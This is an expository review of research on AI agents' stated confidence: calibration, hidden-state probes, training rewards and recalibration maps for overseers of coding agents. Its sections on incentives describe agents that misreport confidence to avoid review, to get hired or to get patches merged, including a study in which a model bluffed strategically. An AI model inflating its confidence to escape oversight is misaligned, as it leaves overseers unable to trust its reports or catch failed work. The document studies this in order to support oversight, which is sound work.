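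Without special training, the agent's reports had an AUROC between 0.46 and 0.58 in the three settings, partly because some outputs gave no number. In one comparison on the shopping task, only 8% of its outputs contained a properly formatted number, and Hathidara counted missing numbers as a confidence of 50%. After training that rewarded accurate confidence, AUROC rose to between 0.68 and 0.85.

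Even the higher figures need careful interpretation, because a report may rank steps correctly because the task is easy, the attempt is going well, or the episode is near its end. A formula using only step number and output length reached an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.86 and beat the trained agent's reports in two of the three settings. With step number and length controlled for, the trained agent's reports still had an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.81, while the untrained agent's were near chance.

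Hathidara then compared successful and failed attempts at the same task. The trained agent could recognise from its first step which tasks it would fail, but it had much more trouble telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. An overseer deciding whether to interrupt a run needs that second ability, which the agent mostly lacked. The overseer could still ask before the work starts for a warning that the task is too hard.

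### The same model or another one

If an agent overrates its own work, an overseer can ask a different model, but that model's number needs correcting too. Kaddour and colleagues had GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini estimate the chance that their own and each other's patches worked, on a sample of 25 tasks, and every combination of judge and patch produced overconfidence. Both models gave GPT-5.2-Codex's patches the higher average. GPT-5.2-Codex gave its own patches 74% and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave its own 72% and GPT-5.2-Codex's 91%. These ratings may reflect a difference in quality rather than favouritism, since GPT-5.2-Codex's patches did work more often over the full set of 100 tasks (35% against 22%).

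It takes fewer resources to keep the same model and change who seems to have written the answer. A chat model receives a conversation divided into the user's turns and its own. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, placed the same answer to a multiple-choice question in either the model's turn or the user's, then asked the model how likely the answer was to be correct. Across six open models, confidence was on average 18 percentage points higher when the answer appeared in the model's own turn. The effect ranged from under 2 points for Llama 3.1 70B to 35 points for Qwen3 30B.

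Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend presenting the model's answer as the user's, since this also reduced calibration error. Their test favoured that result because it asked about all four options for each question, three of them wrong, so almost anything that lowered confidence overall would have helped. Changing the attribution is also unlikely to be enough for software repairs. The reviewing agents in the study by Kaddour and colleagues already received each patch as another agent's work, and their average estimates were still 34 to 55 points too high.

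### Confirming the work or looking for faults

Kaddour and colleagues had more success when they told some of the reviewing agents that their job was to find problems, such as edge cases and gaps, before giving a number. Average confidence fell by 12 to 15 points, and the share of failed patches that the agents rated at 70% or more fell from 72% to 45%. Calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. The extra searching raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52.

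In one case the patch, which failed, added one line to include a new identifier in a library catalogue's search results. The ordinary reviewer found the line consistent with the surrounding code and gave the patch an 85% chance of working. The reviewer looking for faults read further, noticed that a later function would still drop the identifier, and gave it a 25% chance.

Lower numbers make an overconfident agent better calibrated, but they help an overseer choose between patches only if they fall further for the bad ones. GPT-5.2-Codex's numbers fell by 12 points on failing patches and 11 on working ones, so the overseer could have got the same benefit without the search by correcting the ordinary reports for the model's track record. Claude's numbers fell by 16 points on failing patches and 8 on working ones, and Gemini's fell by 18 and 5. For these two models the search may have helped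 distinguish bad patches from good ones, although neither difference was statistically significant.

With the instruction to look for faults, the models also agreed less often and were right more often when they did agree. When asked before the work with the ordinary prompt, all three models predicted the same outcome (above or below 50%) on 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those agreements were correct. Each model succeeded on only 22% to 35% of the tasks, so shared predictions of success were bound to be wrong most of the time. With the fault-finding prompt, the models agreed on 44% of the tasks, and 38% of those agreements were correct. Correct agreements rose from about 11 tasks to 17, while mistaken ones fell from about 76 to 27. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the wording, because the fault-finding agents had also seen the finished patches.

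### Percentages, words and round numbers

Most tests have the model give a number from 0 to 100. ffrench-Constant and colleagues explained in their prompt that 100 means completely certain, 50 a coin flip and 25 a random guess among the four options. An explanation like this makes the numbers easier to interpret, but it may also suggest an answer. On questions whose answers no model could have known, the better models tended to report 25%, even though they guessed right much more often than that.

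A 101-point scale is also finer than the one models use in practice. In one test by Michael and colleagues, 91% of the numbers from ordinary chat models were multiples of five, compared with 61% for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled ten answers to each of a large set of mathematics problems from three small open reasoning models. Fewer than 5% of the answers had a stated confidence below 50%, and wrong answers clustered on the same few high values as right ones. If an agent only ever reports 90%, 95% or 100%, the overseer effectively has a three-point scale.

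Asking for confidence in words is no simpler than asking for percentages. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues offered models seven labels from "very low" to "very high" and converted them to evenly spaced numbers between 0 and 1. For five of the six chat models, calibration error was lower with the labels than with percentages, but this result depends on the conversion, which treats "very high" as complete certainty. The models' confidence also depended more on whose answer it was when they used labels. The average difference in confidence between their own answers and the user's was 27 points with labels, up from 18 with percentages.

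Instead of a probability, the overseer can ask how well a model knows the subject. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, had models name the author of an unsigned text. They separately gave a model only a person's name or username and asked how well it knew that person. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly named the writer of 92% of stories by authors it claimed to know well, and of under 2% of texts by people it claimed not to know at all. An overseer could try asking a coding agent how well it knows a particular software library before giving it the work.

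### Hard questions and easy questions

Researchers can test more models on short questions than on long agent tasks, because each answer takes little work to produce and score. Michael and colleagues gave six sets of questions to 11 models released in 2024 and 2025. The models' average stated confidence was 88%, and they were right 79% of the time.

That nine-point gap is an average of errors in both directions. The models tended to be overconfident on logic problems from the American law school admission test, where they were right 59% of the time. On science questions and SAT reading questions, which were easy for them, every model except the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, was underconfident.

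Psychologists have known this pattern in people since the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect. It can arise without any wish to look competent. If confidence changes less with difficulty than accuracy does, it will be too high on harder questions and too low on easier ones.

To vary difficulty while keeping the type of question constant, Michael and colleagues built a test called LifeEval. The model receives a person's sex and an age that the person has already reached. It guesses the age at death and gives the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American life tables supply the correct probability. For a guess of k years, a margin of r years and a person who has reached age a,

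P(dies between k − r and k + r | alive at a) = Σ Sᵢ × qᵢ

The sum runs over every age i from k − r to k + r. Sᵢ is the chance of surviving from age a to age i, and qᵢ is the chance that someone aged i dies at that age.

With a margin of one year, the models gave an average probability of 34%, when the true figure was 10%. With a margin of 20 years, they gave 81%, when the true figure was 92%. Their stated confidence rose much less than the true probability did. A straight line through the two results crosses the line of perfect calibration at about 66%, which suggests overconfidence on questions with a success rate below that and underconfidence on questions above it. The crossing point would differ for another test or group of models.

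The hard-easy effect was much weaker in the reasoning models than in the chat models. On LifeEval, the reasoning models' stated confidence averaged 53.5%, against a true average of 54.2%, and its correlation with the true probability averaged 0.94. The chat models' stated confidence averaged 66.5%, against a true average of 52.8%, with a correlation of 0.48.

Agents with access to tools have also been worst calibrated on the hardest questions. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, report a calibration error for agents' stated confidence of 0.12 on simple factual questions, 0.45 on advanced science questions and 0.66 on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level problems. Discrimination, measured by AUROC, varied much less, between 0.59 and 0.66. An overseer who relied on measurements from the factual questions would have been roughly right about discrimination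 on the hardest ones but would have greatly underestimated calibration error.

Difficulty does not explain all the variation, because models given the same questions also differ greatly. ffrench-Constant and colleagues wrote 200 multiple-choice questions for *Confidence Bench* and kept them private so that models could not have trained on them. The questions were split equally among spatial puzzles, precise calculations, recall of a particular word in a well-known text, and practically unknowable facts, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a given day.

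Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied for the best Brier score among the 15 models, at 0.103. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst, at 0.367. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105.

Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question. Flash-Lite was severely overconfident on the spatial puzzles and the word questions, and slightly underconfident on the unknowable ones. The two Gemini models come from the same company and generation, but neither is a reliable guide to the other. Flash-Lite also scored worse than the older Gemini 2.5 models. GPT-5's score varied with reasoning effort, at 0.141 on low, 0.117 on standard and 0.121 on high, so an overseer who changes the effort setting should check whether the old record still applies.

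### Models released since summer 2026

Newer models are better calibrated on some tasks. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier vision–language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, showed 19 models 198 portraits and asked whether each was a photograph or AI-generated. Among the 14 models they tested in June, average confidence ranged from 7 points below accuracy to 29 points above it. For five models released in July, the range was from 6 points below to 3 points above. GPT-5.6 Sol was off by 0.1 points, and Claude Fable 5 was underconfident by 5.7 points.

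A model with good average accuracy can still make all its errors in one direction. Claude Fable 5 recognised every AI-generated portrait but mistook 23% of the real photographs for AI. All its errors in that run were therefore "AI" answers, so an overseer should keep separate records for "AI" and "real" answers. Kim and colleagues also found that GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell from 93% to 85% when the prompt contained a different set of labelled examples, so a calibration result from one prompt may not hold for another.

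The same models did worse on other work. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, asked agents 41 questions, three times each, about a collection of invented financial documents. Each answer required facts from several files. When the agents had only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6 Sol stated at least 90% confidence in all 123 of its answers, and 83% were correct. Claude Fable 5 got 95% of its answers in that confidence range right, but only 13 of the 20 answers to which it gave a confidence between 80% and 89%. The automatic grader rejected some correct answers because of how the agents had written them, so the true gaps between confidence and accuracy are probably somewhat smaller.

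The gap was largest on the open conjectures. After Khaitan and colleagues removed problems that were badly worded or already solved, 87 remained. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra's probabilities implied that it would resolve about 54 of them, but it resolved nine, with proofs or counterexamples checked by computer.

| Task for GPT-5.6 Sol | Study | Mean stated confidence | Success rate | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
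| Detecting AI-generated portraits | Kim and colleagues | 92.9% | 92.8% | +0.1 |
| Answering questions from relevant documents | Sánchez | 98.5% | 82.9% | +15.6 |
| Resolving open conjectures (Ultra version) | Khaitan and colleagues | 61.7% | 10.3% | +51.4 |

The gaps grow as the tasks get harder, as the hard-easy effect would predict, but the studies also differ in other ways. The model gave its number before starting work on the conjectures, but with its answer on the other tasks. It had also chosen the conjectures itself and kept only those it rated at 50% or higher. Selecting by an imperfect estimate favours conjectures whose estimate is too high, so some overconfidence would appear even if the model's errors averaged out over all conjectures.

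The inflated numbers still helped to rank the problems. The model resolved four of the 17 conjectures (24%) it had rated at 75% or more, and five of the other 70 (7%). AUROC was 0.71, though that figure is uncertain with only nine successes. A mathematician could reasonably use such ratings to decide which problem to try first, while expecting most attempts to fail.

An overseer can't safely assume that a model's stated confidence will be off by the same amount, or even in the same direction, from one task to another. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on quiz questions, while its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.5, overrated its software repairs by 34 points. The same stated confidence can also correspond to very different levels of accuracy. In the authorship test by Desai and colleagues, Claude Fable 5.2 was right 87% of the time when it stated a confidence of 25% or more. GPT-5.6 Sol was right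 less often in the document test, although it stated at least 90% confidence in every answer.

Published scores for a new model do not fill this gap. Scale AI, one of the organisations behind Humanity's Last Exam, uses each model's stated confidence to calculate a root-mean-square calibration error, which gives large differences between confidence and accuracy more weight than small ones. Like ECE, this figure does not show whether the model is overconfident or underconfident. To find that out for a coding agent, an overseer needs to ask it the same question at the same point in the work across a series of their own repairs.

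## Why a model's stated confidence can differ from what it knows

Suppose an agent has so far been right 40% of the time when it states 80% confidence. An overseer can keep reading its 80% as 40% only while the cause of the overconfidence stays the same. Overconfidence learned in training may persist on familiar work and change on unfamiliar work. If the agent overstates its confidence to get patches accepted, the amount of overstatement may change as soon as the overseer changes the rules for accepting them.

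### Information about correctness inside the model

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of thousands of numbers, called a hidden state. Researchers can fit a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of these numbers, to predict whether the model's answer is right. If the probe succeeds, the hidden state contains information about correctness, even if that information doesn't affect the confidence the model reports.

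Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, fitted two probes to the hidden states of three small open models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. One probe predicted how often the model would answer a question correctly in 50 attempts, using hidden states from a prompt that didn't mention confidence. In Qwen2.5-7B, this probe's output had a correlation of 0.80 with the success rate. The other probe predicted the confidence the model stated when asked only for its confidence.

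A probe's weights define a direction in the space of hidden states, so Miao and Ungar could compare the two directions by their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The similarity stayed below 0.04 in every layer of Qwen2.5-7B. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always close to right angles, so the result shows that the two signals aren't aligned, but not that they conflict.

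Miao and Ungar found stronger evidence that a model's stated confidence can change independently of its accuracy. They identified a direction in the model's activations that separates high-confidence replies from low-confidence ones, then added or subtracted multiples of it while the model rated its confidence. Mistral-7B's average stated confidence on mathematics problems was 65% without the intervention and ranged from 23% to 99% with it. The model wasn't solving the problems during the intervention, so the shift didn't reflect a change in its ability to solve them.

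They also compared prompts that asked Qwen2.5-7B only for its confidence with prompts that asked it to solve the problem and rate its confidence in one reply. The directions for confidence and accuracy were weakly aligned when the model only rated its confidence (cosine up to 0.26) and opposed when it did both (cosine as low as −0.63). This is a reason to ask for confidence in a separate request, though the separate reviewers that Kaddour and colleagues tested were still far too confident.

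Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of a model that raise its stated confidence. They had Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B answer factual questions and then rate their confidence from 0 to 99. For each wrong answer, they copied the conversation, substituted the correct answer, and measured how the swap changed the model's preference for high numbers over low ones. They then took the cases in which the model strongly preferred its own wrong answer to the right one, and estimated how much each connection in the network contributed.

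Removing the 3,000 most important connections, under 0.6% of the total, eliminated 74% to 79% of the preference for high numbers. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the activity of ten components with an average, Llama's calibration error on one set of questions fell from 0.57 to 0.02. These results are good evidence that those components cause much of the inflated confidence in these two models. They are weaker evidence that the models' stated confidence became better at separating right answers from wrong ones, because calibration error also falls when an overconfident model lowers all its numbers.

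Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, predicted coding agents' success from hidden states recorded during whole runs. The agents used Qwen2.5-Coder in two sizes and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, and worked on shell commands, database queries and short Python functions. One method averaged the hidden states at the end of each action, and another measured how the states changed from step to step. The better of the two had an AUROC between 0.70 and 0.84 across the nine pairings of model and task. The best predictor without hidden states, based on token probabilities over the run, scored lower in all nine, with an AUROC between 0.58 and 0.80. The comparison didn't include the agents' stated confidence, so it shows that the hidden states are informative but not how much of that information a stated number would miss.

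*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares stated confidence on factual questions with the confidence a probe estimates from the model's hidden state, using the reasoning models Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B. The probe reads the hidden state after the model has finished reasoning and before it gives its answer. Qwen3-14B answered 27% of one set of questions correctly, and its stated confidence on them had a calibration error of 0.53 and an AUROC of 0.81. On the same questions, a probe trained on a different set had a calibration error of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.91.

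But the probe was much worse at comparing several answers to the same question, where its AUROC averaged about 0.65. It mainly detected which questions the model could answer. Hathidara's trained agent had the same weakness. It was better at recognising tasks it would fail than at recognising bad attempts at a task.

"Knows" here means only that an outside formula can extract the information from the model. The model might not have been able to report it, even if asked differently. All the models in these studies are small enough for researchers to run and inspect themselves, and the studies offer no equivalent results for the commercial models whose stated confidence most overseers see. If the same gap exists in those models, a recalibration map, which converts each stated number into the success rate that went with it in the past, won't close it.

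### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

After learning to predict text, a language model usually goes through reinforcement learning, in which it receives a score for each answer it produces and becomes more likely to produce the kind that scored well. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual scoring teaches models to guess.

Suppose a correct answer earns one point, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns nothing. If a model has a 35% chance of being right, answering earns 0.35 points on average and abstaining earns 0. Answering scores better on average whenever the chance of being right is above zero, so training on this score never rewards a model for admitting uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine, including the software test SWE-bench, grade answers as right or wrong and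 give no credit for abstaining.

They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. If p is the chance of being right, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 3 points (the paper lists it as 2, but its formula gives 3):

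| Chance of being right | Expected score, right-or-wrong grading | Expected score, 3-point penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 0.35 | −1.60 |
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.20 |

This explains why models answer when they should abstain, but an agent that must submit a patch and a confidence level can't abstain. If training scores only the patch, the agent gets the same score whether it reports 10% or 99% confidence, so the score doesn't reward accurate reports.

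In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained the open model Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. When rewarded only for correctness, it got 63% right, with a calibration error of 0.37, a Brier score of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. A model with the same accuracy would get those three scores by reporting 100% confidence every time.

### Rewarding an accurate number

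Damani and colleagues then added a Brier penalty to the reward. If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the model reports a probability q, the reward is

y − (q − y)²

Let p be the chance that the answer is right. The expected Brier penalty is, as before, the squared gap between report and chance plus a term that the report can't change, so the expected reward is

p − [(q − p)² + p(1 − p)] = p² − (q − p)²

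An agent's expected score is highest when the confidence it reports, q, equals its actual chance of success, p. An agent with a 35% chance of success has an expected score of 0.12 if it reports 35% and −0.08 if it reports 80%.

With the Brier term, an honest report has an expected reward of p², where p is the probability that the answer is right. This reward rises with p, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right, even though it could also accurately rate an answer it is sure is wrong. A logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, can favor deliberately wrong answers. Under it, an honest 50% has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with a report of 0% gets 0. Damani and colleagues show that the Brier term avoids this problem because it is bounded.

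The reward is also closely related to the thresholds Kalai and colleagues proposed. If a system accepts an answer whenever q is at least t, and scores it y − t, that score is the threshold scheme's score multiplied by 1 − t. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) shows that adding up this score over every threshold from 0 to 1, then doubling the total, gives exactly the reward Damani and colleagues used. The Brier term therefore suits a developer who doesn't know which threshold each overseer will use.

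The table shows the results of the training, on questions like those in the training set and on an average of six other sets.

| | Before training | Correctness reward only | With Brier term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, similar questions | 39.7% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| AUROC, similar questions | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Calibration error, similar questions | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| AUROC, other questions | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
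| Calibration error, other questions | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |

Changing only the reward greatly changed the model's stated confidence and barely reduced its accuracy. But calibration error was seven times as high on questions unlike those in the training set, so an overseer whose tasks differ from that set would still have to correct the stated confidence a lot.

In later work, Wang and colleagues found a second limit. When they trained Qwen3-8B with the same reward, calibration error fell but AUROC did not rise. A model in reinforcement learning learns only from the reports it makes. If it almost always reports 95%, it gets little training toward 30%, even when 30% would have scored better. Wang and colleagues prove that the training signal for each number shrinks in proportion as the model produces that number less often. When they moved the trained model from an easier mathematics test to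 a harder one, its success rate fell by 39% and its average confidence by only 10%.

Their remedy is to fine-tune the model first on examples that cover the whole range of confidence levels. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise found that models trained with the reward from Damani and colleagues remained overconfident overall and almost never reported very low confidence. Models trained with three related methods gave a few more low confidence reports but showed the same pattern.

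A small study shows how much the choice of training examples matters. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B to report how often it had answered a question correctly in ten attempts. The preregistered plan kept only questions for which the model's most common answer was right, so nearly all the examples carried a confidence of 95%. After training, the model's AUROC fell from 0.55 to 0.51.

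When Cacioli put the other questions back, AUROC rose to 0.77, but the model's accuracy fell by 7.5 points, and this second experiment wasn't part of the registered plan. The model reported almost no confidence levels except 5% and 95%. It was right 22% of the time at 5% and 77% of the time at 95%, so an overseer with a record of its past accuracy could read 5% as 22% and 95% as 77%.

Developers can also use a probe's estimates to train a model to state its confidence more accurately. Xi and colleagues replaced the confidence stated in Qwen3-14B's own sample answers with the probe's estimates, then fine-tuned a model on the edited answers. On unfamiliar question sets, calibration error for stated confidence fell from 0.54 to 0.11, and using the fine-tuned model required no access to hidden states.

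### What a model learns when trained to predict its accuracy

A model could learn to report accurate confidence levels by learning which topics it tends to get right, or by learning to detect how firmly it favours one answer. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, found both, and which one dominated depended on how close the question was to the training data.

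They trained ten small open models to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic, before answering them. Accuracy was the probability the model gave to the correct option. Consistency was how concentrated its probabilities were on one option, right or wrong:

consistency = 1 − (entropy of the probabilities) / log(number of options)

It is 0 if the model treats all options alike and 1 if it gives one option all the probability.

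Before training, the models' stated confidence correlated with accuracy at 0.04. After training, their confidence correlated with accuracy at 0.73 on topics left out of the training set. Part of the gap may come from differences in measurement, because Yax and colleagues asked the models to state their confidence in words for the first figure and read it from a trained probe for the second.

The arithmetic topics in the test closely resembled those in the training set. On these topics, the confidence of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. In medicine, where the test topics were less like the training topics, the correlations were 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency. Across the ten models, the confidence of those trained on arithmetic tracked accuracy on arithmetic questions and consistency on science and medicine questions. The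 further a question was from the training data, the more closely confidence followed consistency.

Like sample agreement, consistency misses confident mistakes, which an overseer most needs to catch. On many medical questions, the trained Qwen3.5-9B predicted high accuracy when its true accuracy was close to zero. Yax and colleagues suggest that such errors may not be detectable from within the model, because it can hold a false belief as firmly as a true one.

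The study covers only factual questions answered without reasoning, so it's uncertain how far it applies to coding agents. If it does apply, an agent that always misremembers the same function in an unfamiliar library would report high confidence in every patch that calls that function. A recalibration map fitted on familiar code wouldn't correct this overconfidence, even if neither the model nor its motives had changed.

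### When the report affects what happens next

The proof that honesty maximises a Brier-based reward assumes that the agent gains nothing from its report except the score. Suppose it also gains a bonus b whenever it reports at least 80%, because its work then skips review. If its true chance of success is p, overstating it as 80% costs (0.8 − p)², so overstating pays whenever

b > (0.8 − p)²

With a bonus of 0.04, the agent's best report is 80% for every patch with a chance of success between 60% and 80%. With a bonus of 0.25, that range extends down to 30%, which includes the typical patch with a 35% chance. If nobody discovers faults in unreviewed patches and the score counts those patches as successes, the penalty disappears and the best report is always 100%.

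The 2011 paper *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* designs scoring rules that restore honesty when forecasters have a stake in the decision. But an overseer has to know roughly how large that stake is to offset it, and nobody can simply look that up for a language model.

Even an agent that cares only about its score may have reason to misreport if its report changes the outcome. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that McCarthy explicitly assumed in 1956 that the forecaster could not influence the event. Suppose a patch has a 60% chance of working as submitted, but a reviewer will repair it if the agent reports less than 80%, raising the chance to 95%. If the agent is asked for the chance that the released version works, no report can be accurate, because any report below 80% makes the true chance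 95% and any other report leaves it at 60%. The agent's best whole-number report under the Brier score is 79%, even though the true chance is then 95%. The overseer can avoid this particular problem by asking about the patch as submitted and scoring the answer on that version.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, prove that under every strictly proper scoring rule, an agent can sometimes score better with an inaccurate report even when exactly one accurate report exists. The agent can gain by pushing events towards an outcome that is easier to predict. In their simulations, errors of more than 5 to 10 percentage points were common. For yes-or-no questions where the report has limited influence, they can design a rule that makes the error as small as they like, but they prove that this is impossible with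 more than two outcomes. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also constructs rules that discourage manipulation for yes-or-no questions.

An agent can also gain by misreporting its confidence when the overseer uses its forecasts to choose between options. Suppose an agent thinks one patch has a 50% chance of working and another has a 10% chance, and the overseer merges whichever gets the higher forecast and scores only that forecast. If the agent reports honestly, the overseer merges the better patch, and the expected Brier penalty is 0.25. If it reports 0% for the better patch, the overseer merges the worse one and never tests the false report, and the expected penalty falls to 0.09.

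According to *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021), no scoring rule always prevents misreported confidence when the overseer picks the top-rated option every time. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) describes a known remedy, giving every option some chance of being selected. Random audits of confident work apply the same idea to review.

### Trained-in bias and deliberate misreporting

An inflated confidence figure does not by itself show that a model is being strategic. The models in the hidden-state studies overstated their confidence on trivia and mathematics questions, even though the prompts gave them no incentive to do so. Miao and Ungar describe the gap as a failure to read out information already present in the model, which is a much simpler explanation than concealment. In the experiment by Damani and colleagues, changing the training reward changed the confidence that models reported,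 which is causal evidence that training contributes to the bias. The case for a trained-in bias is therefore strong for small open models. It is less direct for commercial models, because their developers seldom publish enough about training to trace the cause of a stated confidence level.

To show deliberate misreporting, researchers need evidence that the model has an accurate estimate, reports something else, and does so because of the effect the report will have. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) is the best attempt so far. In its setup, a user either does a task herself or pays an agent to do it, and the agent gets its fee whether or not it succeeds. She doesn't know how honest or able the agent is, and she can find out whether it would succeed only by hiring it.

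Honest reporting is provably not an equilibrium of the two-round game, because an agent could always gain by departing from it. If the user believed every report, she would blame any failure on bad luck, so an agent could bluff without damaging its reputation.

They then put a language model in the agent's place and told it the true chance of success for each task. It claimed high confidence on 98% of the tasks it would probably complete and 56% of those it would probably fail, so a high-confidence report was only 1.8 times as likely for an easy task as for a hard one. The model bluffed more when the prompt gave the present fee more weight relative to later ones. In 95% of the cases where it estimated different payoffs for the reports, it chose the one it expected to pay more.

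The researchers gave the model the true probability, so poor self-knowledge can't explain the bluffs. This is good evidence that a current model can misreport strategically when the prompt explains the game and offers a fee for being hired, but weak evidence that coding agents do so in ordinary use, where nobody gives them a fee or an exact probability.

In a second test, closer to ordinary use, the model answered mathematics questions and estimated its chances of being right. Its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 10 points outside the game and by 19 points inside it. The difference in average confidence between right and wrong answers was 29 points outside the game and 14 points inside it. The setting therefore affected the reports, but a prompt full of references to fees and reputation might change a model's tone without any calculation on its part.

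An overseer can run a similar comparison with their own agent by giving it the same patches twice, once with a note that high confidence avoids review and once without. If its stated confidence is equally inflated both times, the cause is probably a bias that doesn't depend on the consequences. If its stated confidence is higher with the note, the reports respond to consequences, although the test can't show whether the agent reasoned about them or picked up the habit in training.

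### How a correction stops working

When an overseer corrects an agent's stated confidence, whether the agent means to mislead matters less than whether its reports will change in response to the correction. Suppose an agent reports either 95% or 70% confidence in each patch it writes. An overseer fits a recalibration map to 1,000 patches, finds that those reported at 95% are correct 75% of the time, and decides to merge them without review.

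The developer then trains a new version using data on which patches users accepted. It writes equally good patches, but it has learned that reporting 95% confidence gets them merged, so it now reports 95% for 300 patches that the previous version would have given 70%.

| | Patches at 95% | Of these, worked | Share that worked | Failures merged without review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 200 | 150 | 75% | 50 |
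| New version | 500 | 225 | 45% | 275 |

The base rate is still 35%, so the overseer would get no warning from the agent's overall record. The old map still converts a stated confidence of 95% to 75%, and the overseer merges more than five times as many failures.

Fitting a new map would correct the 75% to 45%, but it wouldn't identify the 200 patches that used to stand out. The agent's AUROC has fallen from 0.68 to 0.61. Arghal and colleagues estimated this kind of loss in their game. A user who trusted the misreporting model lost 68% of what she would have gained from an honest one, and 71% of that loss would remain even if she knew exactly how the model misreported.

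A model's weights usually stay fixed between releases, so training can't change its reports each time the overseer changes a rule. The reports can still change if the agent reads the rule, for example in a project's contribution guidelines or in its notes from earlier sessions. The overseer should therefore start a new record of how the agent's stated confidence compares with outcomes whenever the model version changes or the agent can see a new rule. The overseer should also keep checking some of the patches the agent says it is confident in, so that the record includes their outcomes.

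## Correcting the number with a record of past outcomes

An overseer who keeps a record of an agent's reports and their outcomes can fit a recalibration map, which converts each stated confidence into an estimated success rate. Collecting trustworthy outcomes takes far longer than fitting the map. In *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, Khan and Misri (2026) ran all their calculations for 1,065 cases in about 21 milliseconds.

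### Keeping the record

1. Define the class of cases. For the coding agent, this means fixing the model version, the prompt, the point in the work at which the agent reports, the kind of repair and the definition of a working patch.
2. Log every report before anyone knows the outcome, including replies that contain no usable number. These can be common. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, tested eleven small open models, and one of them, Llama 3.2 1B, gave a usable number with only 72% of its answers.
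3. Label the outcomes, applying the same test to every patch, including those the overseer rejected. If only merged patches get a label, the map will describe only patches that someone thought good enough to merge.
4. Fit the map to the earlier cases.
5. Test it on later cases. Its Brier score should beat both the raw reports and a constant report of the base rate.
6. Refit it when the model, the prompt or the source of the tasks changes.

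The fifth step matters because a flexible map can memorise the cases used to fit it. Khan and Misri measured the calibration error of Laya, an open model that sorts texts such as support tickets into categories and gives each category a probability. The average error across four groups of questions was 0.143 without correction. Isotonic regression, a flexible map, reduced it to zero on the cases used for fitting, but only to 0.108 on cases left out.

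### What a fitted map estimates

Write r for the agent's report, g(r) for the corrected probability, and y for the outcome, which is 1 if the patch works and 0 if it fails. The usual way to fit g is to minimise the total log loss over past cases:

−Σ [yᵢ ln g(rᵢ) + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − g(rᵢ))]

Log loss is a proper scoring rule, so among patches with the same report r, the penalty is smallest when g(r) equals the share that worked. As the record grows, a flexible enough map approaches P(right | report = r), the posterior that Bayes' rule gives an overseer who knows only the base rate and the report. In the earlier record of 1,000 patches, 40% of those with a report of 80% or more worked, which matches the earlier result from Bayes' rule.

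Recalibration therefore lets overseers do supra-Bayesian updating without writing down a prior over every possible report, because the record supplies the base rate and both sets of likelihoods.

Platt scaling, named after John Platt, is a common map for yes-or-no outcomes:

logit p = a + b logit r

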